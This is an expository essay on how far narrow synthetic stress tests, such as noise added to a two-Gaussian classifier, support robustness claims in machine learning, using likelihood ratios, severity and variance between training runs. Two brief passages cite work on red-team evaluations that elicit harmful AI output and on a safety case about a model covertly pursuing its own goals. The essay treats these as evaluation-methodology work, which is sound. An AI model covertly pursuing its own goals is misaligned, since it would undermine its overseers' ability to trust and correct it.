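# What narrow synthetic stress tests can show about the robustness of machine learning systems

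## Robustness claims and the experiments behind them

In machine learning, robustness is a system's ability to keep performing acceptably when its inputs, its data or the conditions around it change. A robustness claim covers some set of these changes. For example, researchers might claim that an image classifier stays accurate in fog, or that a diagnostic model works on scans from another hospital. They usually back such claims with stress tests, which evaluate the system on inputs or conditions that are harder than ordinary test data or different from it. Many stress tests are synthetic, meaning that a known procedure, such as adding noise or running a simulator, produces the stress. Many are also narrow, using one trained model, one kind of disturbance and low-dimensional data. It is hard to justify a claim about robustness in general from the results of such tests.

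In an invented example, a team tests a new method for training classifiers on data from two Gaussian clouds in 10 dimensions, one for each class. Each cloud has variance 1 in every coordinate, and its centre lies 1.405 from the midpoint between the two centres. The team trains one classifier on 5,000 points, and it comes very close to the best possible rule, a flat boundary halfway between the clouds. The classifier gets 92 percent of 1,000 fresh test points right. The team then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.45 to every coordinate of the test points. Accuracy falls to 90 percent, and the team writes that the method is robust.

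Nothing is wrong with the experiment, but the sentence covers a good deal more than the team tried.

| | What the team did | What "the method is robust" covers |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | One | Any run of the method |
| Test samples | 1,000 points | Any points from the same source |
| Stresses | Gaussian noise, one strength | Other strengths and other kinds of stress |
| Data | Two Gaussian clouds | Real data |
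| Dimension | 10 | Thousands or more |
| Model size | One small classifier | Larger models |

The row on test samples needs only ordinary statistics. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives sufficient conditions for reading a test score as an estimate of performance on new data from the same source: the test data are independent of the model, they are a random sample from one distribution, and there are enough of them. The team meets these conditions. With 1,000 test points, the 95 percent interval around an accuracy of 90 percent is about ±1.9 percentage points. NIST, the US standards institute, similarly distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", on the questions in a test, from "generalized accuracy", on the wider set of similar questions.

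The other rows need assumptions that the score cannot provide. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the general pattern as $M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$. Measurements $M$ on a set of models $F$ support an inference $I$ only together with assumptions $A$, and broader inferences need more assumptions. In *Are We Learning Yet?*, Liao, Taori and colleagues review 107 surveys of evaluation practice. They use the term internal validity for issues that arise within a single benchmark and external validity for the step from that benchmark to other problems. The team's experiment is internally valid but has a problem with external validity.

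Filling in the rows one at a time may not be enough either. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that two well-supported inferences do not necessarily make a well-supported chain. Suppose the team shows that its result for Gaussian noise carries over from 10 dimensions to 10,000, and separately shows, in 10 dimensions, that it carries over from Gaussian noise to the noise of a real sensor. Neither study tests sensor noise in 10,000 dimensions. Reynolds also borrows a point from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, that the same observations always fit several rival generalisations. The team's data fit both "robust" and "robust to Gaussian noise of strength 0.45 in 10 dimensions", and adding more test points of the same kind, however many, would not distinguish between them.

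### What a robustness claim asserts

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, define robustness with four parts: a target that should stay stable, a modifier that changes, a domain of changes to the modifier, and a tolerance. The target $T$ is robust to the modifier $M$ if

$$\text{for all } m \in D_M:\quad d_T\big(T,\; T|_{do(M)=m}\big) \le \alpha_T ,$$

where $D_M$ is the domain, $do(M)=m$ means setting the modifier to $m$, $d_T$ measures how far the target moves, and $\alpha_T$ is the tolerance. In the invented example the target is accuracy and the modifier is the noise. The team never fixed a tolerance. The domain it tested has a single member, noise of strength 0.45, and the domain in its sentence is anyone's guess. Since the claim begins with "for all", a reader cannot judge it without knowing all of what.

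There are two common ways to fill in the formula. An average-case claim limits the expected loss under a shifted distribution. If $\ell$ is the loss on one example and $Q$ the distribution after the shift, the claim is that

$$R_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big] \le t$$

for every $Q$ in a stated set and some threshold $t$. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, use an average of this sort for damaged images. They define corruption robustness as $\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}(f(c(x))=y)]$, the accuracy after a corruption $c$, averaged over corruptions in proportion to roughly how often they occur in the world.

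A worst-case claim limits the loss under the most harmful change in a permitted set. The standard formula comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

$$\rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $L$ for its loss and $S$ for the set of allowed perturbations, for instance all those below a certain length. If this quantity is close to zero, no allowed perturbation does much harm, except perhaps on a negligible share of inputs.

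The gap between the two kinds of claim can be very large. In the invented example, a typical noise vector has length $0.45\sqrt{10}$, or about 1.4, and the noise lowers accuracy by 2 points. If an adversary instead moves each test point the same distance in the worst direction, straight towards the boundary, accuracy drops from 92 percent to about 50 percent, no better than guessing. Random noise does much less harm because most of its length runs parallel to the boundary, where it doesn't change the classification.

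The position of the maximum or minimum in the formula also matters. Hendrycks and Dietterich write adversarial robustness as $\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\mathbb{P}(f(x+\delta)=y)$, with the minimum outside the probability. Read literally, this formula applies the same perturbation to every input. In the example, pushing all points the same way hurts one class and helps the other, so accuracy would fall only to about 75 percent. Mądry and colleagues' version is stricter because it allows a different perturbation for each input.

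A worst-case guarantee over $S$ also covers any average over perturbations inside $S$, but an average-case guarantee does not cover the worst case. Worst-case guarantees are hard to obtain for neural networks because researchers can seldom compute the maximum loss over $S$ exactly. Mądry and colleagues search for it with projected gradient descent, which increases the loss in small steps and returns to $S$ whenever a step leaves it. They concede that the search could miss isolated perturbations that do much more harm, so surviving such an attack supports a worst-case claim but does not prove it.

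### One model or the method

The team trained one classifier but wrote about a method. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, uses two products to explain the difference between evaluating a classifier and evaluating a learning algorithm. A company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells trains a classifier once and builds it in, so it needs to know how accurate that classifier is. A company that sells a junk-mail filter ships the learning algorithm, which trains a new classifier on each customer's mail, so it needs to know how accurate the algorithm's classifiers tend to be.

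Write $A(D,s)$ for the model that method $A$ produces from training data $D$ and seed $s$, the number that fixes the random choices in training. A claim about a model says that $R_Q(f)\le t$ for one particular $f$. A claim about a method has to say something about the whole spread of models, for example

$$\mathbb{P}_{D,s}\big[R_Q(A(D,s)) \le t\big] \ge 1-\eta ,$$

with $\eta$ a small allowance for bad runs. The team has a single draw from that spread. Dietterich lists four sources of random variation in such comparisons: the choice of test data, the choice of training data, randomness inside the algorithm, and mislabelled examples. A larger test set helps with the test data. To see the effect of the training data or of the algorithm's own randomness, researchers have to run the algorithm several times. They have a further reason to do so in underspecification, the term of D'Amour, Heller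 and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, for training that can return many models with equal scores on ordinary test data and different behaviour elsewhere.

Claims about methods also need a comparison. Freiesleben and Grote distinguish testing the robustness of a fixed model from improving robustness through a choice of method, where the improvement is relative to some default choice. The team had no default, but the best flat boundary could have served as one. It scores $\Phi(1.405)=0.92$ without noise and $\Phi(1.405/\sqrt{1.2})=0.90$ with it, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and 1.2 is the variance per coordinate after the noise. Any competent textbook method would have lost the same 2 points, so the result may describe the classifier fairly, but it doesn't show that the new method improved robustness.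 Effective robustness addresses a similar worry by measuring how far a model's accuracy under a shift exceeds what its ordinary accuracy predicts.

Dietterich asked which of two algorithms will do better on new examples from new domains, a question he called "perhaps the most fundamental and difficult" in machine learning. Unqualified claims that a method is robust tend to rely on an answer to a similar question.

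### The parts of an experiment

A training run is one complete execution of a training procedure that yields one model. D'Amour and colleagues did 50 training runs of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with the same procedure and data, changing only the random seed.

Researchers use a model's error on a finite test set to estimate its error on the whole distribution, which nobody can observe in full. The error on a test set $S$ is $L_S(f)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\mathbb{I}[f(x)\neq y]$, the share of its examples that the model gets wrong. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) puts the 95 percent confidence interval for a test set of 10,000 images at no more than ±1 percentage point.

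A natural shift is a change in data that arises in collection or use. Recht and colleagues provide an example with their new test set for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that has long been the standard test of image classification. They took pictures from a similar period from the photo site Flickr and gave paid online workers the original labelling instructions. They did not alter any pixels, so any differences between the new photographs and the old came from the collection process.

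ImageNet-C is the usual example of a synthetic stress test. Hendrycks and Dietterich ran ImageNet's validation photographs through 15 algorithms that imitate noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts, each at five severities, for a total of 75 corruptions. For each type of corruption, they add up a model's errors over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network that serves as the baseline. Then they average the results over the 15 types. Their definition of corruption robustness weights corruptions by how common they are in the world, but the score counts fog and JPEG compression equally, so even this careful benchmark uses a computable substitute for the quantity they defined.

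Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call a shift synthetic if someone has modified the images and natural if not. This distinction is workable but not clear-cut. They class ImageNet-A as natural because its photographs are unmodified, but its makers kept only pictures that a ResNet-50 had misclassified.

The stress regime consists of the kind and strength of stress, the data size, and the dimension. The invented team's regime is Gaussian noise of strength 0.45, with 5,000 training points in 10 dimensions. A robustness result supports claims only about the regime in which it was obtained, unless someone gives a reason to extend it.

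### Stratified, shifted and contrastive tests

D'Amour and colleagues treat a stress test as a check on a contract, which is an explicit statement of how a model should behave that a test could show to be false. They describe three types of stress test.

A stratified test divides an ordinary test set by some feature, such as skin type for a face classifier, and compares performance across the parts. It can reveal differences between groups that an average hides. An overall drop of 2 points could be a drop of 2 points for everyone, or a drop of 40 points for a group that makes up 5 percent of the data and no drop for the rest.

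The invented team ran a shifted test, which measures average performance on a distribution that differs from the training distribution in a specific way. Testers can transform existing inputs, as in ImageNet-C, or change how they collect the data, as in ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in varied scenes.

A contrastive test modifies each input in ways that should not matter and checks whether the output changes. Hendrycks and Dietterich built a companion benchmark of this kind, ImageNet-P. Each of its sequences contains slightly altered versions of one image, and the score depends on how often the predicted class changes along the sequence.

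The same experiment can look different under a contrastive test, which counts the predictions that change. In the invented example, the noise changes the predicted class of about 56 of the 1,000 test points. Around 38 go from right to wrong and 18 from wrong to right, which produces the 2-point fall in accuracy. For anyone who cares about stable predictions, the 56 changes are the relevant figure. The 95 percent interval for the fall, calculated from the same counts, runs from about 0.5 to 3.5 points.

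### Why researchers use synthetic tests

Despite the many gaps between a synthetic test and a broad claim, researchers have good reasons to use such tests. One is that they know the truth they are testing against. The experimenter has engineered both the signal and the noise in simulated data, according to *Generative and reproducible benchmarks for comprehensive evaluation of machine learning classifiers* (2021). We know that the best flat boundary also loses 2 points because the data came from a known formula, and no such formula exists for photographs. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (2021) makes a similar argument. Some ways of scoring explanations of a model's output require conditional distributions of the inputs. Researchers can compute these exactly for data they designed, but can only approximate them for real data, sometimes very badly.

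Researchers also use synthetic tests because they offer control. To learn how a method responds to correlation between features, a researcher can increase the correlation gradually and hold everything else constant. Synthetic tests are also cheaper. Taori and colleagues, who are critical of relying on synthetic shifts alone, still call them a good starting point because they are precisely defined and easy to apply to any image. Adding noise to 10,000 photographs takes a few lines of code, whereas Recht and colleagues had to find new photographs and pay people to check them. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) also lists low cost as an advantage of synthetic samples.

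Perhaps the best reason to use a synthetic test is that it can isolate one cause of failure. D'Amour and colleagues simulated an epidemic with a simple model in which people pass from susceptible to infected to recovered, then fitted the same model to the early case counts. With a real epidemic, a bad forecast might mean that the model was wrong about how the disease spreads. In the simulation, the model was right by construction, so the only task left was to recover two numbers, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the duration of infection $D$. The early counts determine little more than the growth rate $\beta - 1/D$, which is 0.2 per day both for a transmission rate of 0.3 with a 10-day infection and for a rate of 0.7 with a 2-day infection.

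Experimenters have to choose every condition they control, and those choices can affect the result. *CausalProfiler* (2025), a generator of synthetic tests for methods that estimate cause and effect, warns that the causal graph, the form of the outcome function and the noise distribution are design decisions that shape the data. The invented team chose to spread its noise evenly over 10 coordinates. If it had put the same total variance along the line joining the two clouds, accuracy would have fallen from 92 percent to 79.

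## How far a passed test should raise confidence

The invented team's classifier lost only 2 points of accuracy to noise, which most people would count as a pass. How much a pass should raise confidence depends on how often fragile systems would pass the same test. Write $R$ for "the system is robust" and $F$ for "the system is fragile". Bayes' theorem then gives

$$\frac{P(R\mid \text{pass})}{P(F\mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(R)}{P(F)} \times \frac{P(\text{pass}\mid R)}{P(\text{pass}\mid F)} .$$

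The left side is the odds after a pass, and the first factor on the right is the odds before it. The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a pass if the claim is true divided by the probability of a pass if it is false.

Suppose robust systems pass a test 95 percent of the time and fragile ones 60 percent. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.60, or 1.58, so someone who started with even odds should now put the chance of robustness at 61 percent. A failure has a ratio of 0.05/0.40, or one eighth, and lowers the chance from 50 to 11 percent. If robust systems also pass a harder test 95 percent of the time but fragile ones pass it only 10 percent of the time, a pass has a ratio of 9.5 and raises the chance from 50 to 90 percent. On a conventional scale given in van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, ratios between 1 and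 3 are "anecdotal" evidence and ratios between 3 and 10 are "moderate". A pass on the easier test is therefore anecdotal evidence of robustness, while a failure, at 8 to 1 against, is moderate evidence of fragility.

### When a pass is worth little

Failing a test can be strong evidence against robustness even when passing it is only weak evidence for robustness. If fragile systems pass 60 percent of the time, the likelihood ratio favoring robustness after a pass cannot exceed 1/0.60, or 1.67, even if robust systems always pass. The ratio against robustness after a failure has no such limit. It is 8 in the example, and it would be 40 if robust systems failed only 1 percent of the time. If the claim is that the system never fails, one genuine failure refutes it.

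The imbalance arises because a pass is the more likely result on an easy test. Starting from even odds, the chance of a pass is 77.5 percent. The average confidence after the test, weighted by the chance of each result, must equal the initial 50 percent, so a pass raises confidence much less than a failure lowers it.

A pass can be stronger evidence than a failure, however. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates likelihood ratios for tests that try to make an AI model produce harmful output. If a risky model gives harmful answers 1 percent of the time and a safer one 0.5 percent of the time, a record of 520 independent prompts with no harmful answers favours the safer model by a factor of about 14. If the rates are 0.1 and 0.05 percent, the factor is only 1.3. Kaur notes that at the higher rates a clean record is stronger evidence than a single harmful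 answer. The risky model would be expected to give about five harmful answers, so a record with only one also favours the safer model.

A harsh test can also be uninformative. Kaur imagines an attack that succeeds against 90 percent of risky models and 10 percent of safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. If it instead succeeds against 90 percent of both kinds, its failure is no evidence of safety. Noise so strong that every classifier is reduced to guessing is equally uninformative. The invented team's test was too easy. Any competent method would have passed it, so the pass has a likelihood ratio of about 1 as evidence that the new method improves robustness.

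Researchers rarely know how often fragile systems would pass a test. They can estimate this by running the test on models with a known weakness, but only for the weaknesses they thought to include. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an attempt to weigh evidence this way. Two reviewers tried to assess how strongly test results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro supported the safety case's claim that the model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals of its own. They found the exercise valuable for examining the evidence from different angles, but found its outputs "not directly useful". The ratios in this kind of analysis are usually rough guesses, but even a rough guess can show that a test had little chance of telling robust systems from fragile ones.

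### Severity

According to the philosopher Deborah Mayo in *Severe Testing* (2025), data support a hypothesis only if the hypothesis agrees with them and would very probably not have passed the test so well if it were false. She calls that probability the severity of the test. In the example above, the easy test has a severity of 40 percent and the hard one 90 percent.

The same data can test different claims with different severity. In Mayo's example, 100 measurements of water temperature average 152 degrees Fahrenheit, with a standard error of 1. The claim that the true mean exceeds 151 passes with severity 0.84, because if the true mean were exactly 151, the average would fall below 152 in 84% of such samples. The claim that the true mean exceeds 153 has a severity of only 0.16.

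The same reasoning applies to the invented team's result. The team measured a 2-point fall in accuracy, with a standard error of about 0.75. The claim that the true fall is below 3.5 points passes with severity 0.98, because a true fall of 3.5 points would almost always have produced a measured fall of more than 2. For the claim that the true fall is below 2.5 points, the severity is 0.75, and for the claim that it is below 1 point, 0.09.

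For two fixed hypotheses, severity and likelihood ratios mostly agree, because both improve when fragile systems seldom pass. They differ when there are more than two possibilities. In Mayo's example, a single white swan refutes "all swans are black", so the likelihood ratio favouring "90 percent of swans are white" over that hypothesis is infinite, but the observation does almost nothing to rule out the possibility that 30 or 60 percent are white.

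How much a passed robustness test should raise confidence depends on which kinds of fragile classifier are considered. Suppose robust classifiers pass a Gaussian noise test 95 percent of the time. Some fragile classifiers are sensitive to all noise and pass 10 percent of the time, while others cope only with Gaussian noise and also pass 95 percent of the time. Against the first fragile kind alone, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 9.5 in favor of robustness. A Bayesian who thinks the two fragile kinds equally likely averages their pass rates to 52.5 percent, which lowers the ratio to 1.8, and a pass then raises a 50 percent probability of robustness to 64 percent. Severity depends on the rival that is hardest to detect, so it is only 5 percent here, the rate at which the second fragile kind fails the test. Mayo objects to tests that compare two hypotheses and leave out the rest, but she does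 not extend this objection to all Bayesian inference. A Bayesian can include the other rivals but must then decide how probable each one is.

The two sides also disagree about whether results that the researcher could have obtained but did not should affect the strength of the evidence. Mayo argues that a plan to keep collecting data until a result looks significant weakens the result, because it will eventually reject even a true null hypothesis. Van Dongen and colleagues accept that their likelihood ratios, called Bayes factors, do not depend on the stopping rule once the data are in. They instead make the test severe by design, using specific hypotheses whose predictions differ sharply. In one of their invented examples, a hypothesis predicts success rates of 20 to 30 percent for one treatment and 70 to 80 percent for another. Data on 8 patients that fit this hypothesis well give a Bayes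 factor of 4.4. A vaguer hypothesis, that the first rate is below 50 percent and the second above it, gets only 3.9 from 40 patients. By the same logic, a team that predicts a loss of 1.5 to 2.5 points in advance can get stronger support from a small test than one that predicts a loss "below 10".

They also object that severity ignores context. If the water's normal temperature were 100 degrees, a reading of 152 would call for urgent action, yet the claim that the mean is 153 or more would still get a severity of only 0.16. Mayo replies that such a reading would cast doubt on the instrument, and that ruling out a mean of 100 does not establish that it is 153 or more. She seems to be right about the inference, since the case for urgent action is strong but doesn't depend on the mean being above 153.

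### No failures in n trials

Researchers often report that a system came through every trial. Let $p$ be the chance of failure in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

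Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95 percent of the time.

| Trials without failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) explains the formula to surgeons and includes the statistician Hanley's shortcut that the bound is close to $3/n$ for more than about 30 trials. The paper applies it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a major vessel injury. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the series.

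The bound that a passed test puts on a failure rate depends on what counts as a trial. If one trained model handles 10,000 independent test inputs without error, its failure rate on inputs from that source is probably below 0.03 percent. But the same result is only one trial of the training method, because only one model was trained.

To see why more inputs don't help with the method, suppose a share $q$ of training runs yields bad models that fail on 1 percent of inputs, and the other runs yield perfect ones. The chance that a single trained model passes $N$ inputs is

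$$(1-q) + q\,(0.99)^N .$$

With 10,000 inputs the second term is practically zero, so the chance is $1-q$. It falls to 5 percent only when $q$ reaches 95 percent, which is the bound for one run. Passing on 10,000 inputs therefore makes it very unlikely that this model is bad, but it doesn't show how often the method produces bad models. To lower the bound on $q$ to 5 percent, the researchers would need 59 independent runs that all produce good models.

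*CORE-RL* (2026) uses a bound of this kind for reinforcement learning policies, which are trained systems that choose a series of actions. About 45 episodes without failure are enough to show, with 90 percent confidence, that a policy's failure rate is at most 5 percent. If all 45 episodes use one trained policy, they count as one run of the method that trained it.

Language models add another source of uncertainty because the same prompt can produce different answers. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports results from 100 samples for each combination of model, prompt and temperature (a setting that controls randomness). Estimated failure rates were near zero with few samples, then rose and levelled off as more were taken. About 5.5 percent of answers failed even at temperature zero. If a model answers 1,000 prompts safely,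 once each, the test provides 1,000 samples for estimating its average failure rate across prompts, but only one for estimating how often it fails on any particular prompt.

The true failure rate may be far below the 95 percent upper bound that one run gives. The invented team could reasonably expect its runs to agree, since fitting a flat boundary to 5,000 points in 10 dimensions gives almost the same answer every time. That assumption comes from knowledge of the method, and a score alone does not justify it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows how much such knowledge can matter. In its example, 167 patients receive a new contrast agent for X-rays and none has a serious reaction. The shortcut gives an upper bound of 1.8 percent. If the analyst also expects the new agent to resemble the old one, which caused reactions in 0.15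 percent of patients, the upper bound at the 95 percent level falls to 0.11 percent.

Even priors that are supposed to contain no information can give very different results. After 10 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate ranges from almost zero to 24 percent across these priors. With so few training runs, the data can't justify a confident estimate, so a reader should ask for the other reasons behind it.

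### Related tests and selected results

Suppose a system passes five tests, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.58. Multiplying the ratios gives about 10, which would raise even odds to 91 percent. The multiplication is valid only if the results are independent among robust systems and also among fragile ones. In general, the ratio for two passes is

$$\frac{P(\text{pass}_1\mid R)}{P(\text{pass}_1\mid F)} \times \frac{P(\text{pass}_2\mid \text{pass}_1, R)}{P(\text{pass}_2\mid \text{pass}_1, F)} .$$

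If the five tests use Gaussian noise of nearly the same strength, a fragile system that passes one will usually pass the others. If, after a first pass, fragile systems pass the second test 90 percent of the time and robust ones 98 percent, the second pass has a likelihood ratio of only 1.09. The two passes together then raise confidence in robustness from 50 percent to 63 percent, rather than the 71 percent calculated by treating the tests as independent. If the tests always agree, five passes provide no more evidence than one.

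In *Position*, Oh (2026) makes a similar point about benchmarks, whose tasks often share data sources and design choices. Oh checked whether leading models on a 57-subject knowledge test won consistently, by a meaningful margin, and without depending on a few subjects. The share of comparisons that failed at least one check was nearly the same with 7 subjects as with all 57.

Reporting only the best of several attempts also weakens a result. The attempts might be training runs with different seeds or, less obviously, different simulation designs. If a fragile method passes a test with probability $a$ on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts passes is $1-(1-a)^k$. On the hard test $a$ is 10 percent, so with five attempts a fragile method produces a pass 41 percent of the time, while a robust method almost always does. The likelihood ratio falls from 9.5 to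 2.4, and the chance of robustness after a reported pass falls from 90 percent to 71 percent. With 20 attempts that chance is 53 percent, barely higher than with no test.

Both accounts of evidence can adjust for repeated attempts, but only if the report states how many there were. On Mayo's account, more attempts make the test less severe because the whole procedure becomes less likely to expose a fragile method. A Bayesian uses the probability that the best attempt passes or, better, the results of every attempt.

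### Claims in order of the evidence they need

The claim that an effect can occur needs the least evidence, because one observation is enough if it isn't an error. Kaur gives the likelihood ratio for a reproduced finding as $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the chance that the procedure appears to show the effect when the effect is impossible. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, the ratio is 1,000.

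Showing that method A beats method B on a particular test requires repeated runs of both under the same conditions. If five runs of A all score higher than all five runs of B, the result is fairly convincing, since two identical methods would produce that ordering only once in 252 experiments. The result still applies only to the conditions tested. Oh examined ten public leaderboards and found that more than half of the comparisons between top models failed at least one of the three checks, often because the average depended on a few datasets.

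To support a claim that a model is robust to a particular stress, it must be tested on many independent inputs from that stress. Even if it makes no errors, the test limits only its average failure rate. One network classified twenty million random samples without an error, but an adversary could still find inputs that it misclassified. A worst-case claim therefore requires a proof or, failing that, a search that would probably have found a harmful input if one existed.

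The claim that a method generally yields robust models needs the most evidence. It covers future training runs, other stresses and other data, so researchers have to vary all three or give reasons why the result would carry over. If 59 training runs all pass, the result supports a failure rate of at most 5 percent, but only for the stress and data tested.

The broadest claims are usually the easiest to refute. A single fragile model disproves the claim that a method always yields robust ones, but it does not disprove the claim that 95 percent of runs succeed. At that success rate, ten runs would include at least one failure 40 percent of the time.

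### In defence of the single experiment

In *Are extensive simulation studies always necessary?*, Van Ginkel and Rippe (2026) distinguish two kinds of simulation study in statistics. A proof-of-principle study checks how a technique behaves when that is hard to work out mathematically. It usually generates data under the technique's assumptions and varies only the few factors that matter to the principle. A robustness study examines what happens when the assumptions fail, so it has to vary more factors and include realistic conditions.

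They think many simulations are too large. In a review of 50 papers from ten journals, they counted 86 percent of the factors as necessary, but every journal had at least one paper with an unnecessary factor. Their measure is imperfect because it depends on whether a paper justified the factor in advance, which they acknowledge researchers sometimes forget to do. They also acknowledge that the line between a proof of principle and a robustness study can blur. For example, a demonstration of the central limit theorem might vary both the sample size and the shape of the distribution, as a robustness study would. They suggest stating at the outset that a study is a proof of principle, and naming the principle, to avoid the criticism that the study is too limited.

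The invented team ran something close to a proof-of-principle study but drew a conclusion that would require a robustness study. Its experiment shows that the method can produce a classifier that withstands this noise about as well as the best flat boundary. One run would have been enough if the team had claimed only that. Oh argues that a small evaluation becomes a problem only when someone pairs it with expansive language.

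Single cases are also useful as counterexamples. D'Amour and colleagues' simulated epidemic is enough, without a representative sample of epidemics, to refute the assumption that a good fit to early data determines the rest of an epidemic. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* uses real events in the same way. The safety case assumed that people under ordinary oversight could not cause severe harm. The review cites the faulty CrowdStrike update that disrupted 8.5 million computers in 2024 and a mistaken software release that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012.

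A counterexample refutes a claim only if it meets the claim's conditions. If a classifier fails because of a mislabelled image or a bug in the noise generator, the failure is not evidence about its robustness. If the claim covers only noise below a certain strength, a failure at twice that strength does not refute it.

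## What one training run can show

A stress test on one trained model is only one trial of its training method. How much that matters depends on how much the method's models vary from run to run. Some methods yield almost the same model every time, but with others, two runs of the same code on the same data can yield models whose stress-test scores differ by tens of points.

### What changes between runs

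*Randomness in Neural Network Training* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) divides the sources of variation into two groups. The first is randomness that designers introduce on purpose and that the seed fixes. It consists of random initial weights, random data order, random augmentation (such as cropping or distorting the training images), and random layers such as dropout, which switches off part of the network at each step.

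The second group comes from hardware and software. Computers round their results, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor may add numbers in whatever order its parallel threads finish, so two runs with the same seed can produce different models. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Zhuang and colleagues found a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.10 points from the designed randomness alone and 0.05 points from the hardware and software alone. Removing the randomness from hardware and software added as much as 746 percent to the training time in their tests.

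In long training runs, a single source of randomness is enough to produce nearly all the variation between runs. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained thousands of small networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.160 points when he varied the initial weights, data order and augmentation together, and 0.158 when he varied only the initial weights. He then changed only one weight, multiplying it by 1.001 at the start of training. After 128 passes through the data, the altered network disagreed with the original on 5.14 percent of test images, compared with 5.19 percent for two networks with entirely different seeds. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) has a similar result for a language model with 300 million parameters. The standard deviation of its loss was 0.0082 with everything varying, 0.0076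 with only the initial weights varying and 0.0072 with only the data order varying.

Fixing the random seed makes a result easier to repeat but no more typical of the method, because it is still the result of one seed and results vary widely between seeds.

Some simple methods can avoid this problem. A linear classifier with a convex loss has a single best solution, and training finds it from any starting point. Jordan retrained one on CIFAR-10 and found a standard deviation below 0.01 points. The invented team's flat boundary is similarly stable. Even with 5,000 new training points each time, a boundary midway between the two class averages would on average score only about 0.01 points below the best possible boundary.

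### Splitting the variance of a score

Suppose a researcher trains a model $f$, tests it on $n$ randomly chosen inputs and obtains a score $S$. The law of total variance splits the variance of $S$ into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(S) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(S\mid f)\big]}_{\text{evaluation noise}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[S\mid f]\big)}_{\text{variation between models}} .$$

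The variance in measured scores across training runs has two parts. The first is the variance that would remain if the researcher kept one model and drew new test inputs. The second is the variance of the models' true scores. *A Tale of Two Variances* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this split to explain why one run can misrepresent a method.

If $S$ is an accuracy and the model's true accuracy is $a$, the variance from evaluation noise is $a(1-a)/n$, which shrinks as the test grows. The second part, the variance between runs, does not depend on $n$. For example, a method's models might average 80 percent true accuracy under some stress, with a standard deviation of 3 points between runs. With 1,000 test inputs, evaluation noise has a standard deviation of 1.3 points, so the score's total standard deviation is $\sqrt{1.3^2+3^2}$, or about 3.3 points. With 100,000 inputs, the total is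 still 3.0 points.

The confidence interval usually reported with a score from one run covers only evaluation noise, so it can be far too narrow for a claim about the method.

### Why stress scores vary more

Ordinary test data can leave much of a model's behaviour undetermined. D'Amour and colleagues compare this underspecification to a system of equations with more unknowns than independent equations. Many solutions fit equally well, and in training the random seed often determines which one the model reaches.

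Suppose a classifier receives two measurements, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that are always equal in the training data, and decides by the sign of $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Only the sum of the weights affects its answers on such data. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so the difference between them stays at its initial value, which depends on the seed. If the weights end up summing to 1, and each measurement separates the classes as well as in the invented team's data, every run scores 92 percent on ordinary test data.

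Adding noise with variance 1 to $x_2$ alone changes the accuracy to $\Phi(1.405/\sqrt{1+w_2^2})$. A run that ended with $w_2=0$ still scores 92 percent, one with $w_2=0.5$ scores 90, and one with $w_2=1$ scores 84. The stress test therefore separates models that score the same on ordinary data. Noise added equally to both measurements would not separate them, because it again affects only the sum. A small penalty on the squared weights would remove the variation between runs by pushing every run to $w_1=w_2=0.5$.

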